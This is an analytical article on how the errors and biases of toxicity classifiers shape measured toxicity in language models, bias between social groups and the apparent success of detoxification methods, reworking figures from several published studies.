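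Expected maximum toxicity has no threshold, but it is just as sensitive to isolated errors. If harmless continuations normally score 0.1, but 1% of them end in a cut-off word and score 0.8, the mean score is 0.107. With 25 continuations per prompt, the chance that at least one ends in a cut-off word is about 0.222, so the expected maximum is 0.222 × 0.8 + 0.778 × 0.1, or about 0.26. Doubling the share of cut-off words to 2% raises the mean to only 0.114 but the expected maximum to 0.38.

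The number of samples matters for the same reason. When GPT-2 wrote without a prompt, Gehman and colleagues measured an expected maximum toxicity of 0.44 with 25 samples and 0.65 with 100. They sampled PPLM only 10 times per prompt, because each continuation took 14 seconds, compared with 0.2 for plain GPT-2. On non-toxic prompts, PPLM had the lowest toxicity probability, 17%. The figure was 23% for a model they trained further on non-toxic text and sampled 25 times. With 25 samples, PPLM's figure could have been between 17% and 37%, so it may have scored lowest because it was sampled less.

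If continuations are independent, the formula implies that the standard model's toxicity probabilities on non-toxic prompts, 0.44 at 20 tokens and 0.37 at 100, correspond to flags on about 2.3% and 1.8% of continuations. For the most strictly filtered model, 0.17 and 0.04 correspond to about 0.7% and 0.2%. The flagged share was therefore roughly half a percentage point lower at 100 tokens for both models, and the drop was only slightly larger for the other two filtered models. One possible explanation is that short samples add a similar number of false positives to every model. These would make little difference to the rate for a model that often writes toxic text, but would account for most of the flags on one that rarely does.

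The correction widens the gap for Vicuna. Without detoxification, the published toxicity rates are 51.1% for replies alone and 50.2% for replies with their questions. But if 51.1% is the share of questions with at least one toxic reply, it could correspond to as few as 2.8% of all replies, whereas Llama Guard flagged half of all replies when it was also given the questions.

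## What does the choice of classifier do to measured bias between groups?

Classifiers tend to overrate the toxicity of harmless text that contains words they associate with abuse, and to underrate hostile text that contains none. A model may write more harmless text with such words about one group, and more politely worded hostility about another. The measured ratio of toxicity between the groups then depends partly on which mistakes the classifier makes. If the classifier instead overrated all text by the same proportion, the ratio would stay the same.

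### Words that name groups

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, counted group names in 127,820 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. "Gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. In their test set, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the same was true of the training data, the chance that a comment containing "gay" was toxic was

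0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 = 0.58.

The same calculation gives 48% for "queer", but 11% for "black" and 12% for "white". On this evidence, classifiers' tendency to treat group names as signs of toxicity should distort comparisons by sexual orientation more than those by race.

To correct the imbalance, Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, nearly all harmless, that contained the affected words. They then tested the classifier on template sentences such as "I am gay" and "I hate all gay people", with many group names. AUC rose from 0.952 to 0.960. Adding the same number of random passages lowered it to 0.946, so the choice of passages mattered, though the gain was small.

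A classifier can separate toxic from harmless comments equally well within each group and still distort comparisons between groups. Dixon and colleagues illustrate this with simulated scores for comments containing "tall", "average" or "short". The AUC is 0.93 within each set, but the classifier gives every comment containing "short" a higher score, so the AUC falls to 0.79 when the sets are combined. A study that compared mean scores would find more toxicity in text about short people even if that text were no more toxic than the rest.

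Commercial services still had this problem in 2024, when Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, tested five of them, including Perspective API and OpenAI's moderation service. They took sentences that named a marginalised group, replaced the name with that of a majority group, and compared the scores. Terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised the score in every service and dataset. "Gay" raised it by 0.24 on average, compared with 0.05 for the broader label. Terms for Latino people mostly scored slightly lower than "white".

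The differences were larger in harmless sentences, since a sentence that already scores close to 1 has little room to rise. This makes bias harder to measure, because most of what a language model writes is harmless. Measured bias also depends on the wording of the prompts. Prompting with "gay" could produce a large gap where prompting with "LGBTQ+" produces almost none.

Welbl and colleagues found a similar pattern in generated text. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of their standard model's continuations, but in 4.1% of those that Perspective scored above 0.5, so continuations with the word were flagged about six times as often as average. One of the researchers read 50 flagged continuations as a rough check and found that 34% seemed toxic, 32% were false positives and the rest were unclear.

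### Using an offensive phrase and mentioning it

Someone who rejects a stereotype about Jewish people, for example by writing that it dates from the Middle Ages, has to mention the stereotype. Philosophers distinguish mentioning words in this way from using them. A word list cannot represent this distinction, and classifiers that process the whole sentence often miss it too.

Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested classifiers on hateful statements, each paired with an expert's reply. The longest phrase shared by a statement and its reply was, on average, between three and four words long. The table gives error rates in percent.

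| | Replies wrongly called hateful | Hateful statements missed |
|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen HateBERT | 24 | 78 |
| Perspective, toxicity score | 20 | 37 |
| Perspective, insult score | 4 | 61 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11 | 22 |
| GPT-4 | 9 | 20 |

The percentages are consistent with a test of only about 90 texts of each kind, and the margins of error range from four to ten points. Even so, Perspective's insult score wrongly flagged far fewer replies than its toxicity score did, but missed far more hateful statements. A researcher can change the balance between these two errors by choosing a different score from the same service.

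The error rate also varied with the group being defended. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 12% of replies defending Jewish people and 9% of those defending people of colour, but only about 1% of those defending women or migrants. If a language model rebutted prejudice equally often and politely for all of these groups, a study that used GPT-4 as the judge would still find more "hate" in the model's text about Jewish people.

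Gligorić and colleagues reduced the problem by explaining the difference between use and mention in the prompt, giving examples, and having GPT-4 reason step by step before answering. Wrongly flagged replies fell from 8.9% to 1.6%, while the share of hateful statements that GPT-4 caught fell only from 80% to 78%. Perspective and Detoxify do not take instructions, so this fix works only when the judge is a language model. Gligorić and colleagues also report that GPT-4 flagged 29% of replies containing quotation marks and 7% of the others, but those percentages imply just seven replies with quotation marks.

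### African-American English

Words that are rude in one community can be ordinary in another. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%. In African-American English, a dialect common among but not limited to Black Americans, the second sentence means the same as the first and is not offensive.

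Sap and colleagues trained neural classifiers on two sets of tweets with human labels, and used a statistical model based on vocabulary and census data to identify each tweet's dialect. One classifier wrongly called 46% of inoffensive tweets in African-American English offensive, against 9% of those in what the researchers call White-aligned English. The other wrongly labelled tweets abusive at rates of 26% and 4.5% respectively. The first classifier also passed 7.9% of offensive or hateful White-aligned tweets as harmless, against 1.1% of those in African-American English. Both errors make African-American English look more toxic relative to White-aligned English. In the same year, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) found evidence of racial bias in all five of the Twitter datasets they examined in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*.

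These error rates rely on human labels that may have the same bias. Sap and colleagues tested this by asking separate groups of workers whether tweets in African-American English could offend anyone. Workers who saw only the tweet answered yes 42.5% of the time, compared with 33.1% for workers whose instructions also named the dialect and asked them to consider it. Some tweets that counted as correctly flagged would therefore have counted as false positives if the labelers had received the second set of instructions.

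A reclaimed slur is less clearly harmless when a machine writes it. Welbl and colleagues argue that a language model has no identity, so they do not consider it safe for one to use such words, even if members of the group can. On that view, a classifier could be wrong to flag a person's tweet and right to flag the same words from a chatbot. This position is reasonable for slurs, but it does not justify flagging "his ass" or a reply that rejects a stereotype.

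Welbl and colleagues used tweets in the two dialects as prompts. Among the prompts themselves, Perspective scored 27.9% of those in African-American English and 15.4% of those in White-aligned English above 0.5. The next table gives the results for the continuations, with standard errors after the human ratings. The filtered model was trained only on documents that scored at most 0.05.

| | African-American English prompts | White-aligned English prompts |
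|---|---|---|
| Standard model, toxicity probability | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Standard model, mean human rating | 0.11 ± 0.04 | 0.10 ± 0.02 |
| Filtered model, toxicity probability | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Filtered model, mean human rating | 0.02 ± 0.03 | 0.04 ± 0.04 |

Welbl and colleagues conclude that people found similar levels of toxicity for both dialects, contrary to the automatic scores. The evidence for a contradiction is weaker than it looks because the two measures combine scores differently. Toxicity probability depends on the highest-scoring of 25 continuations, while the human figure is the average share of raters who called a continuation toxic. If flags were independent across continuations, toxicity probabilities of 0.72 and 0.59 would mean that about 5.0% and 3.5% of continuations were flagged, a gap of 1.5 percentage points.

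With only 100 continuations for each combination of model and dialect, the human ratings are too imprecise to detect a gap that small. For the standard model, the standard error of the difference is √(0.04² + 0.02²), or about 0.045, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.08 to 0.10. This is compatible with no gap, a gap as large as the automatic one, or a gap in the other direction. The raters also saw the prompt, while Perspective scored the continuations without it.

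Filtering also reduced dialect bias by one measure and increased it by another. The difference between the dialects' toxicity probabilities fell from 0.13 to 0.08, but their ratio rose from 1.22 to 1.57.

### Hostility without offensive words

Classifiers often miss politely worded hostility. In the 2024 tests, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues used ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about social groups, many of them demeaning without any slur or swear word. Perspective wrongly flagged 1.2% of the harmless statements but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones. On Civil Comments, where the abuse is more explicit, it missed 20.9%. Positive words such as "lucky" and "health" were among those that most often led the five services to pass a hateful text.

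Google's general text-moderation service had the opposite problem on the same collection. It labelled 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people toxic, although only half were. Switching services could therefore greatly change a model's measured toxicity towards a group, even though both services receive the full sentence.

These two errors can reverse a comparison between groups. Suppose a model writes 100 continuations about each of two groups, A and B. Open insults containing listed words are equally common for both groups. The model more often mentions slurs to report or reject them when writing about group A, and more often writes hostile remarks in polite language about group B.

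| Type of continuation | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, mentions a listed word | 12 | 4 |
| Open insult with a listed word | 4 | 4 |
| Hostile, no listed word | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless, no listed word | 82 | 82 |

A word list flags everything in the top two rows, 16 continuations about group A and 8 about group B. The ratio is 2.0, so the model appears twice as toxic about group A. A careful reader would instead object to the open insults and the polite hostility, which account for 6 continuations about group A and 14 about group B, a ratio of 0.43.

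Suppose a context-aware classifier flags every open insult, a quarter of the harmless mentions and half of the polite hostility. It flags 3 + 4 + 1 = 8 continuations about group A and 1 + 4 + 5 = 10 about group B. The ratio of A to B is 0.8, which reverses the word list's result but still understates how much worse the model treats group B.

More generally, let m be the share of harmless mentions that a classifier flags and h the share of polite hostility that it flags. With the counts in the table, and a classifier that catches every open insult, the difference between the groups is

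(12m + 4 + 2h) − (4m + 4 + 10h) = 8(m − h).

Group A looks worse whenever the classifier flags harmless mentions more often than polite hostility. A word list, with m = 1 and h = 0, gives the largest possible error. In the tests above, Perspective flagged about 20% of the replies to hate speech (m = 0.20) and 25% of the hateful statements in ToxiGen (h = 0.25). If those rates applied here, it would flag 6.9 continuations about group A and 7.3 about group B, and a researcher would probably report no bias. The rates come from two different datasets, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that a large difference can go undetected when a classifier flags harmless mentions about as often as polite hostility.

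### Two classifiers, opposite conclusions

Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation*, compared two context-aware classifiers. They had GPT-3 complete prompts about women and men from the HONEST templates and from *BOLD* (2021), a set of sentence openings from Wikipedia. They generated five completions per prompt, joined each to its prompt, and scored the combined text with Detoxify and Perspective API. The table gives the mean score for women divided by the mean score for men. A higher temperature makes the model choose less likely words more often.

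| Temperature, tokens | BOLD, Detoxify | BOLD, Perspective | HONEST, Detoxify | HONEST, Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 10 | 1.83 | 0.85 | 1.22 | 1.30 |
| 1.0, 30 | 1.62 | 0.83 | 1.31 | 1.29 |
| 0.6, 10 | 1.60 | 0.84 | 1.46 | 1.41 |
| 0.6, 30 | 1.61 | 0.83 | 1.88 | 1.36 |

On BOLD prompts, Detoxify rated the text about women at least 60% more toxic than the text about men, while Perspective rated it about 16% less toxic. They disagreed in all four settings, so the disagreement is unlikely to be due to one unusual sample. On HONEST prompts, both rated the text about women as more toxic. Both classifiers process whole sentences, so giving a classifier context does not by itself make its bias measurements reliable. The human ratings column in the paper's results table is empty, so this experiment can't show which classifier was closer to readers' judgement.

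The cause is also unknown, but the results could differ even if the classifiers agreed about toxic text. Detoxify gives many harmless sentences scores very close to zero, while Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" 0.06. Most completions of Wikipedia sentences are harmless, so Perspective's mean may mainly reflect these background scores. Suppose, in another invented case, that 1% of the texts about women and 0.5% of those about men are toxic, and that two classifiers both give every toxic text 0.90. The first gives every harmless text 0.001. The second gives harmless texts 0.05 if they are about women and 0.065 if they are about men. The ratio of the mean score for women to the mean score for men is then 1.82 with the first classifier and 0.85 with the second, close to the published ratios. At a threshold of 0.5, both classifiers would flag only the toxic texts, so both would give a ratio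 of exactly 2.

Scoring the prompt along with the completion may add to the problem, because any effect of a word like "woman" or "Muslim" on the score then applies to every text, not just to completions that repeat the word. Akyürek and colleagues chose this input because classifiers are not built for partial sentences, which is a fair concern. Scoring the prompts alone would show how much of a gap exists before the model has written anything.

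Toxicity ratios between groups are also unstable when the averages are very low. Using GPT-2 and BOLD prompts about religion, Akyürek and colleagues found that text about Sikhism was 18 times as toxic as text about Hinduism when the model generated 10 tokens, but only 3.8 times as toxic when it generated 40. A ratio of 18 could come from means of 0.018 and 0.001, for example, and adding 0.005 to both would cut the ratio to 3.8 without changing the difference. The paper gives the ratios without the means, so we can't tell how large the difference was.

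Other settings had smaller effects that could still change a conclusion. For GPT-2, increasing the length from 10 tokens to 50 raised the female-to-male toxicity ratio from 1.07 to 1.43 on BOLD prompts, but on HONEST prompts the ratio fell from 1.27 to 1.23. With 10 tokens on BOLD, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.6 made text about men more toxic than text about women. When Akyürek and colleagues used only the most toxic of 20 completions per prompt, as expected maximum toxicity does, text about Hispanic and Latino Americans scored 1.32 times as high as text about European Americans. When they averaged the ten most toxic, the ratio was 1.05.

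### Toxic text that is not about the group

A toxicity score does not identify the target of an insult. Akyürek and colleagues report that GPT-2 completed a prompt about a bride with a statement that a man rapes her, which Detoxify scored 0.98. Another completion, which began with "the ladies" and called a man a fool, scored 0.88. Both completions raise the average toxicity score for women, although neither insults women.

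The sentence about the bride is disturbing, and a model that often describes women as victims has a bias worth measuring. But this bias is different from hostility towards women, and the two may call for different remedies. Akyürek and colleagues suggest also testing in the other direction, with prompts that begin with something undesirable, such as "Math is difficult for", and checking which gender appears in the completion.

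Another option is a regard classifier, which measures how positively or negatively a text portrays a particular group. *BOLD* uses one trained on completions about women and men, gay and straight people, and Black and White people, and applies it only to gender and race because the training data covered so few groups. In the GPT-3 experiment, the female-to-male ratio for regard stayed between 0.98 and 1.04 in all eight settings, so a researcher using only that measure would have found near-equality. Detoxify rated the same text up to 1.88 times as toxic for women as for men.

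*How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) reports regard, sentiment and toxicity side by side, which helps to separate these properties. But it measures toxicity only with Detoxify, counting a text as toxic if any of the classifier's categories scores above 0.5. Its results therefore can't show whether other toxicity classifiers would find the same gaps between groups.

### Comparing word lists with toxicity classifiers

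Few studies apply both a word list and a toxicity classifier to the same prompts and compare the resulting bias. In Touileb and Nozza's test of Scandinavian language models, the word list HurtLex and the classifier Perspective gave different gaps between women and men, but translation and off-topic output may explain part of the difference.

Zayed, Mordido and colleagues (2024), in *Why Don't Prompt-Based Fairness Metrics Correlate?*, made a similar comparison with ten English models, including GPT-2. They prompted the models with HONEST's templates and measured gender bias both by HONEST's share of completions with a hurtful word and with a BERT toxicity classifier. How biased each model appeared relative to the others depended on the measure, which supports the idea that word lists and classifiers can rank models differently. However, the paper shows this only in a chart of rescaled values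 and does not state that both measures used the same completions. It also gives no separate scores for women and men, so it cannot show whether the measures ever differ on which group fares worse.

Their measure of toxicity bias also ignores direction. It adds up how far each group's toxicity lies from the average of all groups, whether above or below. A model that writes more toxic text about women gets the same score as one that writes equally more toxic text about men. With such a measure, Detoxify and Perspective could both show bias in GPT-3's text, and so appear to agree, even if each rated a different group's text as more toxic.

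The choice of prompts also causes disagreement between bias scores. Zayed and colleagues scored several prompt collections with the same toxicity measure, and the bias scores still correlated poorly across models, at 0.3 for gender and 0.18 for religion. They raised these correlations to 0.90 and 0.98 by rewording the prompts and searching for the combinations that agreed best. Because they selected the prompts for agreement, the high correlations are weak evidence that the results are correct. Zayed and colleagues acknowledge that measures can agree and still capture the wrong thing.

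Large evaluation suites can make it impossible to separate the two causes. In *ROBBIE*, Esiobu, Tan and colleagues (2023) combined six prompt collections but paired each with a particular classifier. For example, they scored text from BOLD prompts with a ToxiGen classifier and text from the Regard templates with a regard classifier. They summarized bias as the share of groups for which they could not rule out an above-average rate of negative text. For the largest BLOOM model they tested, this share was 52% on BOLD, 75% on a set of adversarial prompts and 33% on the Regard templates.

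BOLD and the adversarial prompts shared a classifier, so the gap between 52% and 75% must come from something else, such as the prompts or the groups they cover. The lower figure on the Regard templates could come from the prompts, the classifier or chance. All scores on those templates are multiples of one sixth, which suggests that they cover only six groups, in which case a single group can move the result by 17 percentage points. Running both classifiers on all the text would have separated the effect of the classifier from that of the prompts.

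### What happens to the model when the classifier is biased

Developers also use toxicity classifiers to decide what a model learns, and a biased classifier can then make the model worse at text by or about certain groups. Welbl and colleagues measured this using loss, the average of −ln(p) over the tokens of a text, where p is the probability the model gave each token. A higher loss means the model predicts the text less well.

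The standard model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. A model trained without documents that had high Perspective scores had higher losses for both, and the increase was larger for women. The increase was also larger for text about marginalised ethnic groups than for text about European Americans. It was largest for Hispanic Americans, although the standard model had predicted text about them better than text about any other ethnic group (a loss of 3.46, compared with 3.68 for European Americans).

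Even before filtering, the standard model had a higher loss on tweets in African-American English (5.53) than on those in White-aligned English (4.77), so it gave a typical token in African-American English less than half the probability it gave one in White-aligned English. Only about 0.07% of the training documents were in African-American English. Filtering widened the gap, probably because Perspective gives the dialect higher toxicity scores, so the filter removes more of the few examples there are.

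Loss can also miss serious bias. Some methods leave the model unchanged and instead reject its output when a classifier objects. Suppose such a filter accepts all other text but only a share ε of texts about female actors. The probability that the whole system produces a given text about them is then at least ε times what it was, and the loss per token on a text of n tokens rises by at most

−ln(ε) / n.

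If the filter rejects 99 in 100 texts about female actors, ε is 0.01, and the loss on a 100-token text rises by at most 0.046. The system would almost stop writing about female actors, but its loss would barely rise. By comparison, Welbl and colleagues' smaller model, with less than a third as many parameters, had a loss 0.25 higher on ordinary web text. When they tested a filter that keeps the best of several samples, the loss rose by only 0.09 to 0.13 for every group, and they warn against taking such small, similar increases as a sign of low bias. Counting how often the filter rejects text about each group would be a more direct check.

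## Why can a detoxification method look better under one classifier than another?

Researchers usually judge a detoxification method by how far it lowers a toxicity classifier's scores, so the classifier's errors affect comparisons between methods as well as between social groups. A method may look better under one classifier because it removes exactly the words that classifier reacts to, or because researchers used the same classifier to filter the training data or steer the model. If a method works well, so little toxic text remains that most of what the classifier flags can be harmless.

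### Removing the words but not the hostility

Suppose ten of a model's 100 continuations are toxic, six with swear words and four without. Method A removes the swearing from five of the six, but three of those five are still just as hostile. Method B makes three of the six with swear words and two of the four without harmless.

| | Toxic to a careful reader | Contains a swear word |
|---|---|---|
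| No detoxification | 10 | 6 |
| Method A | 8 | 1 |
| Method B | 5 | 3 |

A list of swear words ranks A first, but a careful reader prefers B. A context-aware classifier can make the same mistake if it relies mainly on strong words.

Methods that adjust the probability of each token are especially likely to produce results like A's. *DSCD* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes one that combines the predictions of the model layers it associates with toxic or false text, then favours tokens to which the final layer gives a higher probability than this combination does. For example, the final layer might give "idiot" a probability of 0.4 and "person" 0.2, while the combined prediction gives them 0.8 and 0.1. Dividing the final layer's probabilities by the combined ones gives 0.5 for "idiot" and 2 for "person", so "idiot" goes from twice as likely as "person" to a quarter as likely.

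In one test of DSCD, Dong and colleagues used a prompt that invites the model to finish the phrase "she's full of" with "shit". DSCD cut the average probability of that word by 48.7%. But we can't tell much about the rest of the sentence from the probability of one word. When they ran the method in reverse to make the output worse, one model added "She is a liar and she is manipulative" after the masked swear word. Removing only the swear word would leave that accusation in the text.

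Their main experiment tests for harmful answers, not insults. Its prompts come from SafeEdit, a dataset of attempts to trick a model into answering requests that it should refuse. The researchers compared DSCD with DINM, an earlier method that permanently changes the layer where the model's internal state differs most between safe and unsafe answers. GPT-4o and a classifier based on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, each classified the answers. The table gives the percentage of Llama2-7b-chat's answers that each classified as safe, averaged over five types of test. The DSCD rows use the version that locates the toxic layer separately for each input.

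| | RoBERTa | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 57.5 | 42.9 |
| DSCD | 65.9 | 45.7 |
| DINM | 95.2 | 61.3 |
| DINM and DSCD | 98.8 | 63.7 |

The detoxification methods rank in the same order under both judges, but the gains are much smaller under GPT-4o than under RoBERTa. With RoBERTa as the judge, DINM cut the share of unsafe answers from 42.5% to 4.8%, compared with a drop from 57.1% to 38.7% with GPT-4o.

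Dong and colleagues argue that the gap arises because the RoBERTa classifier only detects whether certain tokens from its training data appear, without understanding the answer. They do not test this claim, and it is probably too strong, since RoBERTa processes the whole text. The classifier could still rely mostly on particular words, as Detoxify did with "stupid" in the sentence about an essay.

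RoBERTa and GPT-4o probably did not score the same set of answers. Dong and colleagues don't state that they did, and the percentages imply different sample sizes. RoBERTa's percentages are consistent with 210 answers per test for the unmodified model, 700 for DINM and 135 for the combination. GPT-4o's are consistent with 35 for the unmodified model and at most 49 for the other two.

If all the answers were independent random samples, DINM's 18.5-point gain under GPT-4o would have a margin of error of about 10 points. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference between that gain and the 37.7-point gain under RoBERTa. Adding DSCD gained a further 2.3 points under GPT-4o, but the margin on that figure is about 9 points, so it doesn't establish that the combination is better than DINM alone.

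On DangerousQA, a set of dangerous questions, the judges disagreed about whether DSCD helped at all. The table again gives the percentage of answers judged safe. Both judges' percentages are consistent with samples of 101 answers, though the judges may not have scored the same answers.

| | RoBERTa, before | RoBERTa, with DSCD | GPT-4o, before | GPT-4o, with DSCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, uncensored | 40.6 | 62.4 | 86.1 | 82.2 |
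| Qwen2 | 86.1 | 85.2 | 67.3 | 73.3 |
| Mistral | 62.4 | 45.5 | 65.4 | 69.3 |
| Llama 2, chat | 94.1 | 98.0 | 39.6 | 34.7 |

For all four models, results improved under one judge and worsened under the other. GPT-4o's changes are only four to six answers each and could be chance, but RoBERTa's gain of 22 answers for the uncensored model and loss of 17 for Mistral are probably too large to be. GPT-4o is not necessarily the more accurate judge here. It rated the uncensored Llama far safer than the safety-trained chat version, which is surprising enough to suggest an error in the judging or the table.

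The paper's comparison with ordinary fine-tuning methods shows clearer signs of error. Four rows of GPT-4o results for the uncensored Llama match the RoBERTa results to the second decimal place. Two different classifiers would almost never agree that closely on 20 percentages, so these GPT-4o rows cannot be used to check the RoBERTa results.

Yi and colleagues found a similar gap for Vicuna, where Goodtriever's large reduction in measured toxicity disappeared once the classifier also received the questions. Both experiments are consistent with some methods removing offensive wording more effectively than harmful meaning, but neither isolates this effect because the classifier was not the only thing that changed.

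### When one classifier has several jobs

Hartmann and colleagues found 29 papers that use Perspective to filter a language model's training data. They describe a loop in which researchers use Perspective's scores as training labels and then use Perspective again to evaluate the resulting model. If the classifier is wrong about a type of text, the model learns the mistake, and the evaluation counts it as success.

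The effect is clearest when a classifier filters a model's output. Suppose 100 of 1,000 texts are toxic, and the classifier catches 80 of them with no false positives. Replacing those 80 with harmless text leaves 20 toxic texts, all of which the classifier misses.

| Who checks the output | Toxic texts found before | Toxic texts found after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A careful reader | 100 | 20 | 80% |
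| The classifier that did the filtering | 80 | 0 | 100% |
| A second classifier with unrelated errors | 80 | 16 | 80% |
| A second classifier with similar errors | 80 | 4 | 95% |

The second classifier measures the reduction in toxicity correctly only if its errors are unrelated to the first one's. Two classifiers trained on the same comments may well miss the same texts. Perspective and Detoxify both draw on Jigsaw's labelling work, so agreement between them is weaker evidence of a real reduction than agreement between classifiers with separate origins.

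Welbl and colleagues avoided part of this problem by filtering output with a separate BERT classifier, which they trained on Civil Comments. The filter generates up to four continuations and stops at the first that BERT scores below 0.01. If none does, it returns the one with the lowest score. They still filtered training data with Perspective, partly because it most closely matched the classifier that would grade the result.

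This filter cut Perspective's toxicity probability from 0.87 to 0.31 on toxic prompts and from 0.44 to 0.05 on non-toxic ones. It did better than even the strictest training-data filter. So a method can produce large gains under Perspective without using it, although the two classifiers may fail on some of the same text.

Welbl and colleagues correlated each classifier's scores with human ratings to measure how well they agreed. In the next table, 1 means the classifier and the raters ranked the texts in the same order, and 0 means their rankings are unrelated.

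| | BERT | Perspective |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Training data filtered with Perspective | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| Output filtered with BERT | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| Both filters | 0.43 | 0.17 |

If filtering with a classifier mainly removed the cases it judges well, that classifier's agreement with people should fall the most. This happened when Perspective filtered the training data: its agreement fell much more than BERT's. But when BERT filtered the output, BERT's agreement rose slightly while Perspective's fell. Perspective's use as both filter and evaluator therefore can't be the only reason it became less reliable in all three filtered settings. These correlations come from samples of 300 texts per setting, which the researchers selected partly by Perspective score.

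Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens (2024), in *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation*, found that changing the classifier made little difference. They studied reward-guided decoding, in which a small reward model scores each candidate for the next token. The method adds this reward r, multiplied by a strength β, to the language model's own score z for the token:

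new score = z + β × r

The scores are logarithmic. If the reward for "idiot" is 0.1 lower than for "person", a strength of 10 divides the odds of "idiot" relative to "person" by e¹, about 2.7, and a strength of 50 divides them by e⁵, about 148.

The reward models were trained on two million toxicity-labeled comments published by Jigsaw. The researchers used them to steer GPT-2-Large on 10,000 of the RealToxicityPrompts prompts, following the standard procedure. Because retraining can change Perspective's scores, they also measured toxicity with an open classifier based on RoBERTa, and they report the same relative results with both. The fluency figures are the same in both sets of results, which suggests that both classifiers scored the same text.

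The slower version of the method, RAD-V, runs the reward model separately for each candidate token, while the faster RAD-Q scores all candidates at once. Troshin and colleagues trained one RAD-Q model to copy RAD-V's scores and another directly on the labelled comments. The table gives expected maximum toxicity at three strengths, with candidates limited to the 20 most likely tokens.

| | Perspective, β = 50 | RoBERTa, β = 50 | Perspective, β = 100 | RoBERTa, β = 100 | Perspective, β = 200 | RoBERTa, β = 200 |
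|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-V | 0.184 | 0.118 | 0.149 | 0.072 | 0.115 | 0.039 |
| RAD-Q, copying RAD-V | 0.212 | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.089 | 0.117 | 0.038 |
| RAD-Q, trained on labels | 0.185 | 0.135 | 0.143 | 0.084 | 0.113 | 0.056 |

The two classifiers agreed on large differences in toxicity but not on small ones. Both found that stronger steering reduces toxicity, and both ranked the three models in the same order at a steering strength of 50. At 100, they disagreed about which model was best. At 200, Perspective rated all three almost equally, with the label-trained model slightly ahead, while RoBERTa rated that model clearly last.

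The measured toxicity rate also depended on the classifier. For RAD-V at a strength of 10, Perspective flagged at least one continuation for 7.7% of prompts and RoBERTa for 22.3%. At a strength of 200, the figures were 0.2% and 2.1%. The same increase in strength therefore reduced the measured rate 39-fold with Perspective and 11-fold with RoBERTa.

This is good evidence that a second classifier does not always change a ranking. But the models in the table are closely related: they were trained on the same comments, and one copies another. If they all leave the same kind of polite insult in place, a classifier that detects such insults will raise all their toxicity scores without changing the order much. Methods that work in different ways, such as those Yi and colleagues tested, could change places more easily.

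### When most flagged texts are harmless

Even a classifier that played no part in detoxification becomes a worse guide as toxic text becomes rare. Two numbers describe its errors. **Sensitivity** is the share of toxic texts that it flags, and **specificity** is the share of harmless texts that it passes. If a share p of all texts is toxic, the classifier flags

sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p).

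The measured toxicity rate is the rate of correct flags plus the rate of false positives. If a classifier has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98, a model whose output is 10% toxic has a measured rate of 0.080 + 0.018 = 9.8%. If detoxification cuts true toxicity to 1%, the measured rate falls to 0.0080 + 0.0198 = 2.8%. Correct flags make up 82% of all flags before detoxification but only 29% after it.

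True toxicity fell by 90%, but the measured rate fell by only 72%. The second classifier, with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.998, produces a different result for the same output.

| | First classifier: flagged | First classifier: correct flags | Second classifier: flagged | Second classifier: correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of texts toxic | 9.8% | 82% | 6.2% | 97% |
| 1% of texts toxic | 2.8% | 29% | 0.8% | 75% |
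| Measured reduction | 72% | | 87% | |

The second classifier misses twice as much toxic text as the first, but the reduction it measures is closer to the true 90%. When toxicity is rare, avoiding false positives matters more for this comparison than finding every toxic text.

False positives can also make the worse of two methods look better. In the earlier example, 1% of the model's output is toxic, but the first classifier flags 2.8% of it. One method halves true toxicity, which lowers the measured rate to 2.4%. Another leaves all the toxic text in place but avoids half of the harmless text that the classifier wrongly flags, perhaps by steering away from a topic such as gay rights. This lowers the measured rate further, to 1.8%.

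Welbl and colleagues used human ratings to identify a rise in false positives. At least three of their 49 annotators rated each continuation. Few texts from detoxified models score high for toxicity, so they included extra high-scoring texts and reweighted the results to correct for the oversampling.

On average, methods that lowered Perspective's scores also lowered the toxicity that people perceived. But among continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75, people judged far fewer to be toxic than expected from the scores, and the gap grew as detoxification became stronger. With the strongest detoxification methods, most of these high-scoring texts were false positives.

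The two findings are compatible. In the worked example, the measured rate also falls when true toxicity falls, even though most of the remaining flags are wrong. The average still shows that the model has improved, but a high score is no longer good evidence that a particular text is toxic.

Some of the errors were easy to recognize. After both the training data and the output were filtered, Perspective gave toxicity scores of 0.95 to a continuation advertising double bass and bassoon lessons and 0.90 to another describing a Belgian-style beer.

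Other cases depended on the rating rules. Annotators were unsure whether to count quoting toxic text or rudeness towards a hateful group as toxic. Their agreement was 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so a different panel might have counted somewhat fewer or more false positives. There is least evidence for the strongest combination, which added PPLM to both filters, because it produced only three texts in the highest score band, too few for a reliable error rate.

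Names of social groups were common in the flagged continuations. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the standard model's flagged continuations, but in 30.2% of those from the model with the most strictly filtered training data. For "muslim", the share rose from 3.9% to 11.7%.

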